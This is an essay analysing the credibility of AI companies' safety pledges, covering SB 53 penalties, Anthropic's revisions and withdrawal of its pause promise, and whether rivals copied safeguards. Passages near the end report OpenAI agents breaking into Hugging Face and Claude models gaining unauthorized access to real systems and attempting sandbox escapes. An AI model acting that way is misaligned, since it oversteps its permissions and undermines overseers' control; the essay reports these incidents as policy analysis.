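Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs where they can, even though it makes war more likely. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that they usually do the opposite. A state that ties its hands may have to fight a war it could have avoided, so states keep their options open and tend to sink costs when they need to look serious. Reiter finds that every alliance since 1945 has flexible language about when its members must fight. Given that language, no state has clearly violated an alliance treaty since then. An AI company whose framework leaves the hardest judgments to the company could have a similarly clean record without the framework ever forcing it to do anything it disliked.

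### When does it pay to break a pledge?

A developer that cares only about its own interests will keep a pledge if

*G* ≤ *L* + *A* + *T*.

*G* is the gain from breaking the pledge, *L* the legal penalty, *A* the audience cost, and *T* the future value of being trusted. *A* includes immediate losses, such as cancelled contracts and resignations. *T* is what the company loses later because people no longer believe its other promises. If a breach might stay secret, *L*, *A* and *T* all count for less.

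The legal penalty is the easiest to estimate. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that doesn't faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek the penalty (Steptoe).

California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and the state was working out how to apply it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A US Department of Justice task force is targeting California's AI laws, but Moses still listed SB 53 among the current laws in mid-November.

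The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of that month. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. OpenAI loses money, but a $1 million fine would still hardly affect its decisions.

Suppose that keeping a pledge would delay a new model and cost such a company $2 billion. The table compares the $2 billion saved by breaking the pledge with several possible penalties, including those in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the earlier bill's penalties as up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The table uses a computing cost of $1 billion to calculate these penalties.

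| Penalty | Maximum | Time needed to earn it | Loss of trust and goodwill needed to prevent a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $1.999 billion |
| SB 53, if each day of a 90-day breach counted separately | $90 million | 16 hours | $1.91 billion |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 18 hours | $1.9 billion |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual revenue | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $0.5 billion |

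Under SB 53, nearly all the deterrent against breaking a pledge has to come from audience costs and the possible loss of future trust. To be deterred, a developer would have to expect the reactions of customers, staff and investors to lose it about 4% of a year's revenue. That is possible after a scandal, but far from certain after a technical breach that few people understand.

The law's other terms may matter more than its fine. It protects whistleblowers, who can sue if their employer retaliates, which makes a secret breach riskier. An official finding that a company had violated its own safety framework might also frighten customers much more than a critic's blog post would. Steptoe mentions the loss of public goodwill alongside the penalties.

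The value of future trust depends on how long the company expects to need it. Suppose trust brings in $300 million a year, paid at the end of each year, and the company discounts future income by 15% a year. If that income continues indefinitely, trust is worth $2 billion today, just enough to prevent the breach without any law. But if the company expects the race to end in two years, trust is worth only about $490 million.

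Patell and Guest describe what they call the power shift problem for governments. States keep their promises to each other largely because they will deal with each other again, and overwhelming power would weaken that restraint. The gains from breaking a promise may also grow so large that today's penalties look trivial. A company with ten times OpenAI's revenue would earn enough to cover the maximum SB 53 fine in about a minute. They also note that intentions can shift as people come and go or change their minds, so one chief executive's sincere pledge is weak evidence of what the next will do.

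### Breaking a pledge and rewriting it

The calculation above assumes that the company breaks its pledge while the pledge is in force. Usually, the company can more easily change the pledge first.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a large developer make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds and reduces risks, but the law doesn't prescribe a particular threshold or require a promise to pause. It penalizes a developer for ignoring its published framework, but not for replacing it with a weaker one. A company that had promised to pause could therefore delete the promise, continue training and tell the public up to 30 days later.

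The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A developer that secretly dropped a safeguard and still claimed to use it could face legal trouble even if nobody was harmed, while one that openly explained why it no longer wanted the safeguard would be at much less legal risk.

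The best-known pledges may not even fall under the duty to comply. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Williams and Freund mention one of these, a Frontier Compliance Framework, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If the duty covers only that framework, Anthropic could depart from its scaling policy without violating the duty, provided it did not make misleading statements about the policy.

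SB 53's reporting rules also miss many serious events. For example, a model's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but not if it only allows a break-in. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought its narrower scope was a mistake.

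European law makes withdrawal less useful. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and signatories can update their frameworks if they explain the changes to the EU's AI Office. But the code is only one way to meet duties imposed by the AI Act, so a developer that leaves it must still assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its most capable models. The European Commission can demand further safeguards, restrict a model, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer still has a lot of influence over the details, but a regulator can reject its new threshold as inadequate, whereas California only requires the developer to publish and justify it.

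The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as illegal deception of consumers. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over privacy violations, 5,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The penalty was so large partly because Facebook had violated an earlier commission order as well as its own promises. Safety thresholds are harder to enforce this way than privacy promises, because a customer who buys a chatbot subscription may not care how the company trains its next model.

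Investors can also sue over false statements, so a company that sells shares to the public has another reason to be careful about what it says. But a promise that the company "aims" to do something is hard to prove false, and an honest announcement of a new policy is not deception. Deception law can therefore discourage companies from pretending to keep a pledge, but it gives them little reason not to withdraw one.

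### Who can rewrite the pledge?

If a developer loses little by withdrawing a pledge, the pledge's strength depends on who must agree to the withdrawal. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can advise against a change but cannot veto it. It has more power over the choice of outside reviewers, which requires its approval.

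The trust has indirect power because it elects a majority of the board. Fortune reported in October 2026 that one share, held through a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's powers have no end date, but they too can change. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the seven founders, so he shares in that voting majority. He can also propose changes to the safety policy.

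This structure protects the policy from pressure by shareholders who want faster releases, because they could not outvote the founders or replace most of the board. But shareholders could not force Anthropic to keep a pledge either, nor could customers, competitors or the state of California. A rival who wants to know whether the pledge will survive has to judge the intentions of a small group whose members and views may change.

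The July 2026 version of the policy was the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. Some changes added restrictions, such as the trust's right to demand outside reviews, and the company publishes a list of the changes. Still, a competitor that based a two-year plan on any one version would probably have had to revise the plan.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. This is stricter than California's 30-day deadline, but it still allows Anthropic to give no advance notice. Schelling's buyer had a strong position because the board could not meet for months. A developer lacks that advantage if its leaders can change a policy and apply it on the same day.

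### Do audiences punish broken promises?

When fines are small and amendments are easy, how hard a pledge is to take back depends largely on whether people punish the company for breaking its word. Most of the evidence on such punishment comes from foreign policy.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz tested the idea with survey experiments. Americans read about a president who either stayed out of a conflict after one country invaded another, or threatened to push back the invaders and then did nothing. The outcome was the same in both versions, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. It was higher still if the president had gone further before backing down, for instance by moving troops. Many respondents worried that empty threats would damage the country's reputation.

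This supports Fearon's theory that people object to the inconsistency itself, not just to the policy. But disapproving of an imaginary president is easier than cancelling a useful subscription or leaving a well-paid job. In a similar experiment, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*) found that a president could reduce the damage by saying that new information had justified the change. AI developers can nearly always point to new information, and SB 53 requires them to publish a justification.

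In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. Leaders usually avoided clear threats and kept their options open. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. Foreign governments, especially authoritarian ones, often did not understand that a democratic leader might be in trouble at home for backing down.

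The survey evidence and the historical evidence are compatible. Surveys can show that people dislike broken promises, while history shows leaders avoiding promises they might have to break. If leaders avoid clear threats because they fear the consequences, audience costs could be real and still rarely appear in the historical record. But they would then lead to vague pledges more often than binding ones.

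For AI companies, the historical doubts seem more important than the survey results. Customers may welcome a broken pledge if it gets them a better model sooner. Competitors may not know whether the company's staff are angry enough to resign. Staff are probably the audience best able to hold a company to its pledge, since they know more than outsiders and are hard to replace, but their threat to resign weakens if AI can do more of their work. Williams and Freund thought that, because of Anthropic's old pledge to pause, releasing a model without proper safeguards would do more harm to its reputation, although they had already doubted that the company would pause.

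### Why irreversible pledges can be dangerous

The ability to change a pledge may weaken it, but it also lets a developer correct a threshold that could turn out to be a mistake. Developers set their thresholds before they know which abilities will be dangerous, how to test for them or which safeguards will work.

A company bound to the original text of Anthropic's 2023 policy would have wasted effort that could have gone into more useful precautions, as Anthropic's own list of changes illustrates. The policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and operate without people as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them, and made the threshold a checkpoint for further study. It also stopped requiring full tests every three months, because teams had been favoring frequent tests over thorough ones. Later, it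 concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

A more serious mistake would be to promise something that can't yet be done. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the highest standard of security against theft by foreign governments isn't currently possible. If a company had irrevocably promised to meet that standard before training its next model, it could not train the model until somebody invented the necessary methods, while its rivals could continue. People who think AI is too dangerous to develop without such security might welcome the result, but the company would not have knowingly agreed to it.

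Suppose an irrevocable pledge brings a developer a benefit of 2 if the threshold is sensible and a loss of 6 if it is a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is *p*, the pledge is worthwhile only if 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 6*p*, which means *p* must be below one quarter. Anthropic has revised its thresholds often enough that a chance this low seems optimistic for a detailed technical rule meant to last several years. A simple promise, such as letting an outside evaluator see every new model, is less likely to become obsolete.

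A severe commitment can also distort the evidence, because a company that faces an expensive pause at a threshold has a reason to conclude that its model has not reached it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for changing its policy. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. Their argument is strongest when the company judges its own models, since an outside evaluator with no stake in the answer would remove much of the temptation.

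Singer and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks partly because lawmakers did not know enough to write detailed rules. Their limited knowledge is a good reason to allow changes, but not to let a company make them alone and explain them afterwards.

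A pledge can be hard to change without being permanent. A developer could promise six months' notice before weakening a threshold, or require the agreement of an outside body that doesn't profit from releases. A rival deciding whether to slow down for the next few months needs to know only that the pledge will last that long. If the threshold proves too lax, the company should be able to tighten it immediately. If it proves too strict, a six-month wait is a serious but limited burden, and an outside body could shorten it when the evidence was clear.

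## What happened when keeping a pledge became costly?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest AI safety framework, and its frequent revisions have left a detailed record. Anthropic kept some of the policy's promises at real expense, but it withdrew the best-known one, the promise to pause, before ever having to act on it.

### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or showed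 early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Each higher level required stronger protections against misuse and theft.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better methods, so the promise covered training as well as release.

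To stop in time, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power, a measure that counts better methods as added computing power, grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be safe. If a test triggered a warning before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had either put them in place or shown that the test was too cautious.

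Other parts of the text were just as firm. Anthropic expected "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It refused to accept competitors' equally dangerous models as an excuse, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. It could imagine substantially loosening the rules only in consultation with governments and only in an extreme emergency that went beyond ordinary competition, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

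Anthropic reserved the right to amend the policy but expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause pledge was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### Looser rules in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made it easier to escape. Williams and Freund explain that the earlier emergency exception covered something like a rogue state on the brink of causing a global catastrophe. The new one covered any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If that developer posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, on the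 grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. From then on, the pause pledge depended on what competitors did, although many people still regarded it as unconditional.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which it lists on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. But it also relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet, by allowing six months between tests instead of three and dropping the fixed margin, which nobody knew how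 to measure reliably. Both changes were reasonable, but a competitor could have concluded from them that Anthropic was likely to change rules it found hard to follow.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. Two months later, it released its first ASL-3 model without the detailed tests for ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023, and Garrison Lovely (2025) objected in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had since set capability thresholds for ASL-4 and that the 2023 policy was outdated. A spokesperson also denied that the company could update the policy "at any time", since changes had to go through the process described in the previous section, but only Anthropic's own bodies have a say in that process.

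### A pledge kept in May 2025

The policy's first demanding test came with Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. The policy required them unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below the threshold. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out.

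*Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's account of the decision, describes the safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, monitor users' prompts and the model's answers, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. The weights are a very large file, so this limit would slow a thief down. If they filled a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take more than a day, during which somebody might notice.

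In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei puts the cost of the classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. At that rate, a company that spends $2 billion a year running its models would spend about $100 million of it on classifiers. That is a lot to spend on a voluntary rule, but only a twentieth of the $2 billion that a delayed model cost in the previous section's example. The classifiers also block some harmless questions.

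In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, explains that blocking dangerous requests reliably took work from many departments with other priorities, and that the written requirement got them to cooperate. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like it, though he is unsure that this was the best use of so much effort. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the policy's success. But Amodei also notes that some competitors have no such classifiers, which suggests that commercial pressure alone does not produce them.

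### The standard that moved first

Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences would stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

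Anthropic argued that protection against such people was unnecessary at this level. It was concerned that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and they were more likely to bypass the public version's safeguards than to steal the model. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. But an outside criminal could take over one of those employees' accounts, and a model stolen for commercial reasons might still spread to more dangerous people.

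The timing was awkward because Anthropic had little need to change the standard that week if its defences already met it. Otherwise, the original wording would have required Anthropic to improve its defences or restrict the model. Outsiders could not tell whether the defences met the old standard, and the change does not prove that Anthropic ever broke its rules. But the policy's clearest success came with a less demanding security standard than the one Anthropic had published two months earlier.

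### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause

By February 2026, another threshold was becoming a problem: the one for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy, dropping the junior-researcher threshold and keeping a higher one, a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

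Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends that the industry adopt security good enough to stop most foreign governments, but says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone. It promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In April, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company already has that freedom, whereas a commitment in Schelling's sense would remove the freedom to continue development.

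Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

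Anthropic said its original plan had relied on how governments and competitors would react. When a model reached a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade them to do the same. Under the plan, governments would be helping by the time the requirements became too hard for one company to meet.

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic therefore had only a weak case to put to governments, which had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the higher requirements might also be impossible for a company to meet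 alone. Anthropic considered defining them so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

The argument about a lone pause is sound, because in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken, a developer that binds itself to restraint whatever its rival does will end up behind. But the argument was equally sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and expressly refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic had since changed its estimates of how much help it would get and how much it would lose by keeping the promise.

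The argument is also weaker for a developer in the lead. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause by the leader slows the growth of the danger until another developer takes the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was arguably the leader when it made the change. Anthropic accepts part of this point, since having a clear lead over everyone else is one of the situations in which it still promises to delay.

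Amodei has since written that many policymakers are more open to taking action. That weakens one of the reasons for the withdrawal, but the July 2026 version still contained no unconditional promise to pause.

### Had Anthropic broken its word?

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate took place. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka also recalled employees saying they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

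These are one person's memories of private conversations, but there is also written evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had earlier rebuked a critic for saying that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger called the conditions "very clear" and pointed to the promise in bold type on the second page. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded in 2026 that much of the original text and many of his colleagues' statements had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He thought this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism, and he counted himself among those at fault. Williams and Freund likewise concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it.

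Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a central aim, unlike better safeguards and rules that governments could adopt. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he had suggested wording for an escape clause that would let a company stop following its commitments if somebody who ignored them was close to building more capable models. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had described the policy as a weaker commitment than many of his colleagues had.

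This is a good defence of Karnofsky, who did not work at Anthropic when it made the promise, but a weaker defence of the company. The 2023 policy contained no such clause, only the exception for extreme emergencies. Version 2.0 did contain one, but Anthropic did not invoke it. To do so, Anthropic would have had to show that a specific competitor was endangering the world and publicly admit the danger. It avoided both requirements by rewriting the policy. Mowshowitz objected that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so from the start, and that Anthropic was now prepared to reach dangerous thresholds first.

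Hubinger said in his defence that he had described where the policy drew its lines, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation. Because that had become very unlikely, he thought people should now put less faith in them. His distinction is useful because critics wanted to know whether the policy would last, and a pledge can state its conditions precisely and still be easy to withdraw.

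The critics generally did not insist that Anthropic keep the promise regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the rules later. But he thought only "statements of intent" remained, and agreed with Habryka that the company should stop using the word "commitment" for rules it could change when it liked.

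Anthropic had also benefited from the promise while it lasted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas agreed that it had played some part in recruitment. On regulation, he answered that the voluntary trial had been useful because its failure taught companies, before any government had written precise thresholds into law, that nobody could set sensible ones years in advance.

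Both sides agreed that people would be angry. Karnofsky worried that rigid commitments push companies into harmful mistakes, and he saw the anger as a further reason to avoid them. Mowshowitz saw it as the way such commitments are enforced. The anger is an audience cost, as described in the previous section, and it can deter a company only if people get angry even when the company has a good reason for changing its mind.

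### Schelling's test

Schelling required a commitment to be visible and hard to undo. Anthropic's promise was highly visible, and it changed the company's conduct for a time, as the safeguards of May 2025 show. But it was too easy to undo, because Anthropic could release itself from the promise, and it did so before the promise had required it to pause.

A competitor could have foreseen this in 2023 by backward induction. It only had to imagine Anthropic with a stronger model and no adequate safeguards, and ask whether the company would stop or amend the policy. Anthropic would lose some trust by amending it, but might lose its place among the leading developers by stopping. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero, according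 to Mowshowitz.

Even a fairly trusting competitor had reason to doubt the promise. If it gave the promise an 80% chance of surviving each revision, the chance of surviving all four revisions through version 3.0 was 0.8⁴, or 41%. That is too low for the stag hunt described earlier, in which a rival restrains itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. At 85% per revision, the chance would have been 52%, just enough.

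A real pause might still have influenced people who had ignored the promise. Williams and Freund argue that stopping would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. This is Fearon's idea of sinking costs, since only a really worried developer would give up so much. Williams and Freund doubt that a written report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would instead make Anthropic look deluded and over-alarmist, and help its competitors raise money and hire staff. He also believed that some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. Nobody can tell from this episode who was right, because Anthropic did not pause.

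Chris Painter of METR liked the change's emphasis on public reports and goals, but worried that without thresholds that could halt development, the danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Even if Anthropic might not have kept its promise to pause, the promise gave employees and outsiders a definite moment to object.

### How well did companies keep cheaper promises?

One company's record might be unusual. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers sixteen companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, beginning in July 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting their weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content, but none required a company to stop developing AI.

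The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little above half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, though the company may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so the study probably underestimates what they did to protect their weights. It is more reliable as a measure of what a competitor or customer could find out. By that measure, most companies had given outsiders no evidence that they were keeping one of the promises that mattered most, even though they could have described their security in general terms with little harm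 to themselves.

### A line that Anthropic held

In the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it kept two other limits under much heavier pressure. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree to the department's terms.

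This was compellence as Schelling described it, with a specific demand, a deadline and a punishment. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic stood to lose much more than the original contract, because the designation could also drive away businesses that work for the military. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

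Anthropic kept the two limits that the government asked it to drop, but not its pledge to pause, partly because a pause threatened the company more. A company that loses government business has less income but can still train models, whereas a long pause might have ended Anthropic's position at the frontier. The two limits were also closer to Schelling's "no gas" than to a capability threshold. It was clear without a laboratory test that the government was asking Anthropic to drop them, and everybody would have noticed if Anthropic had given way, so its reputation with staff and customers was fully at stake.

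The refusal may not have depended on any earlier commitment, since Amodei also argued that the two uses were wrong or unsafe. Mowshowitz drew the related conclusion that there is more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. A company taking a stand now already knows what it will lose by doing so.

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said that the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the principle that the department could use its models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had rejected. After criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement within days to spell out the limits on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal did not stop a competitor from taking the work, though it may have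 made it easier for OpenAI to ask for such limits, or harder to do without them.

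## Have rivals slowed down after one developer did?

Since 2023, AI developers have widely copied each other's safety frameworks and occasionally adopted each other's safeguards, but there is little evidence that any of them slowed down because a rival did. A few people can write a safety framework in a few months. A safeguard costs money for as long as it runs. For example, classifiers add about 5% to the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A developer that slows down may fall behind its rivals.

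### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published theirs that summer. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published a framework or a draft around that deadline. These eleven companies and Nvidia make up the twelve that METR counted in December 2025. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then, so at least eight signatories were missing from METR's list.

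The deadline seems to have mattered more than Anthropic's example, since only two companies followed Anthropic in the eight months before Seoul, while six published frameworks within a few weeks of the Paris summit. But the governments at Seoul could ask for thresholds partly because three companies had already shown what a framework with thresholds looked like. Anthropic may therefore have influenced Meta or Amazon through governments. Even that is uncertain, because METR had proposed the idea and the British government was asking companies for such policies in autumn 2023.

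Legislation explains less of the early spread of frameworks. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both date from 2025, after most of the twelve companies had published theirs. Companies could see such rules coming, since California's legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024. The 2025 rules now give them a reason to keep a framework whatever their competitors do.

Fewer companies adopted the more demanding parts of the frameworks. Eleven of the twelve frameworks describe how the company will protect its model weights, but only eight contain conditions for halting development. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks emphasize the risks of particular uses rather than catastrophes. Even the promise to protect weights may not have changed much, since the study of the White House commitments found little public evidence of such protection.

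Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI's framework still included a promise to halt, which probably helped to slow Astra's development. This suggests that the companies were not simply imitating Anthropic, since imitators might also have dropped their promises.

### Safeguards

Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI set out extra protections of its own the next month. OpenAI might have done this even if Anthropic had done nothing, because both companies' models were becoming capable of helping with such weapons at about the same time, and each company had a framework that called for protections when that happened.

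Better evidence of influence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that this disclosure prompted the company to investigate its own tests. The company found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, which Gizmodo thought might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also concluded from OpenAI's account that it needed to strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models, and then built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape.

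OpenAI's conduct clearly changed Anthropic's in this case, but it did so by revealing a danger, not by holding back. Anthropic had reason to fix its sandboxes even if OpenAI never fixed its own, and it did not need to trust OpenAI's promises to do so.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei believes that a responsible company can influence others more generally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", a phrase Karnofsky also used, in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then encourage its competitors to adopt it. He stresses that this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

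The main force Amodei describes is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and a company notices when it loses them. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company when he describes it, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. A competitor would then get a false impression of what researchers want.

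Recruitment is also more likely to spread cheap practices than expensive ones. Suppose winning a researcher from a competitor is worth $5 million. A company would then pay up to $50 million for a practice that won it ten researchers. To justify the $2 billion delay in the earlier example about penalties, the company would have to win 400.

Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' standards, its lead also speeds up the whole field. A company that wants to influence others' safety practices therefore has a reason to build the most capable models, and its competitors respond to those models as well as to its practices. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

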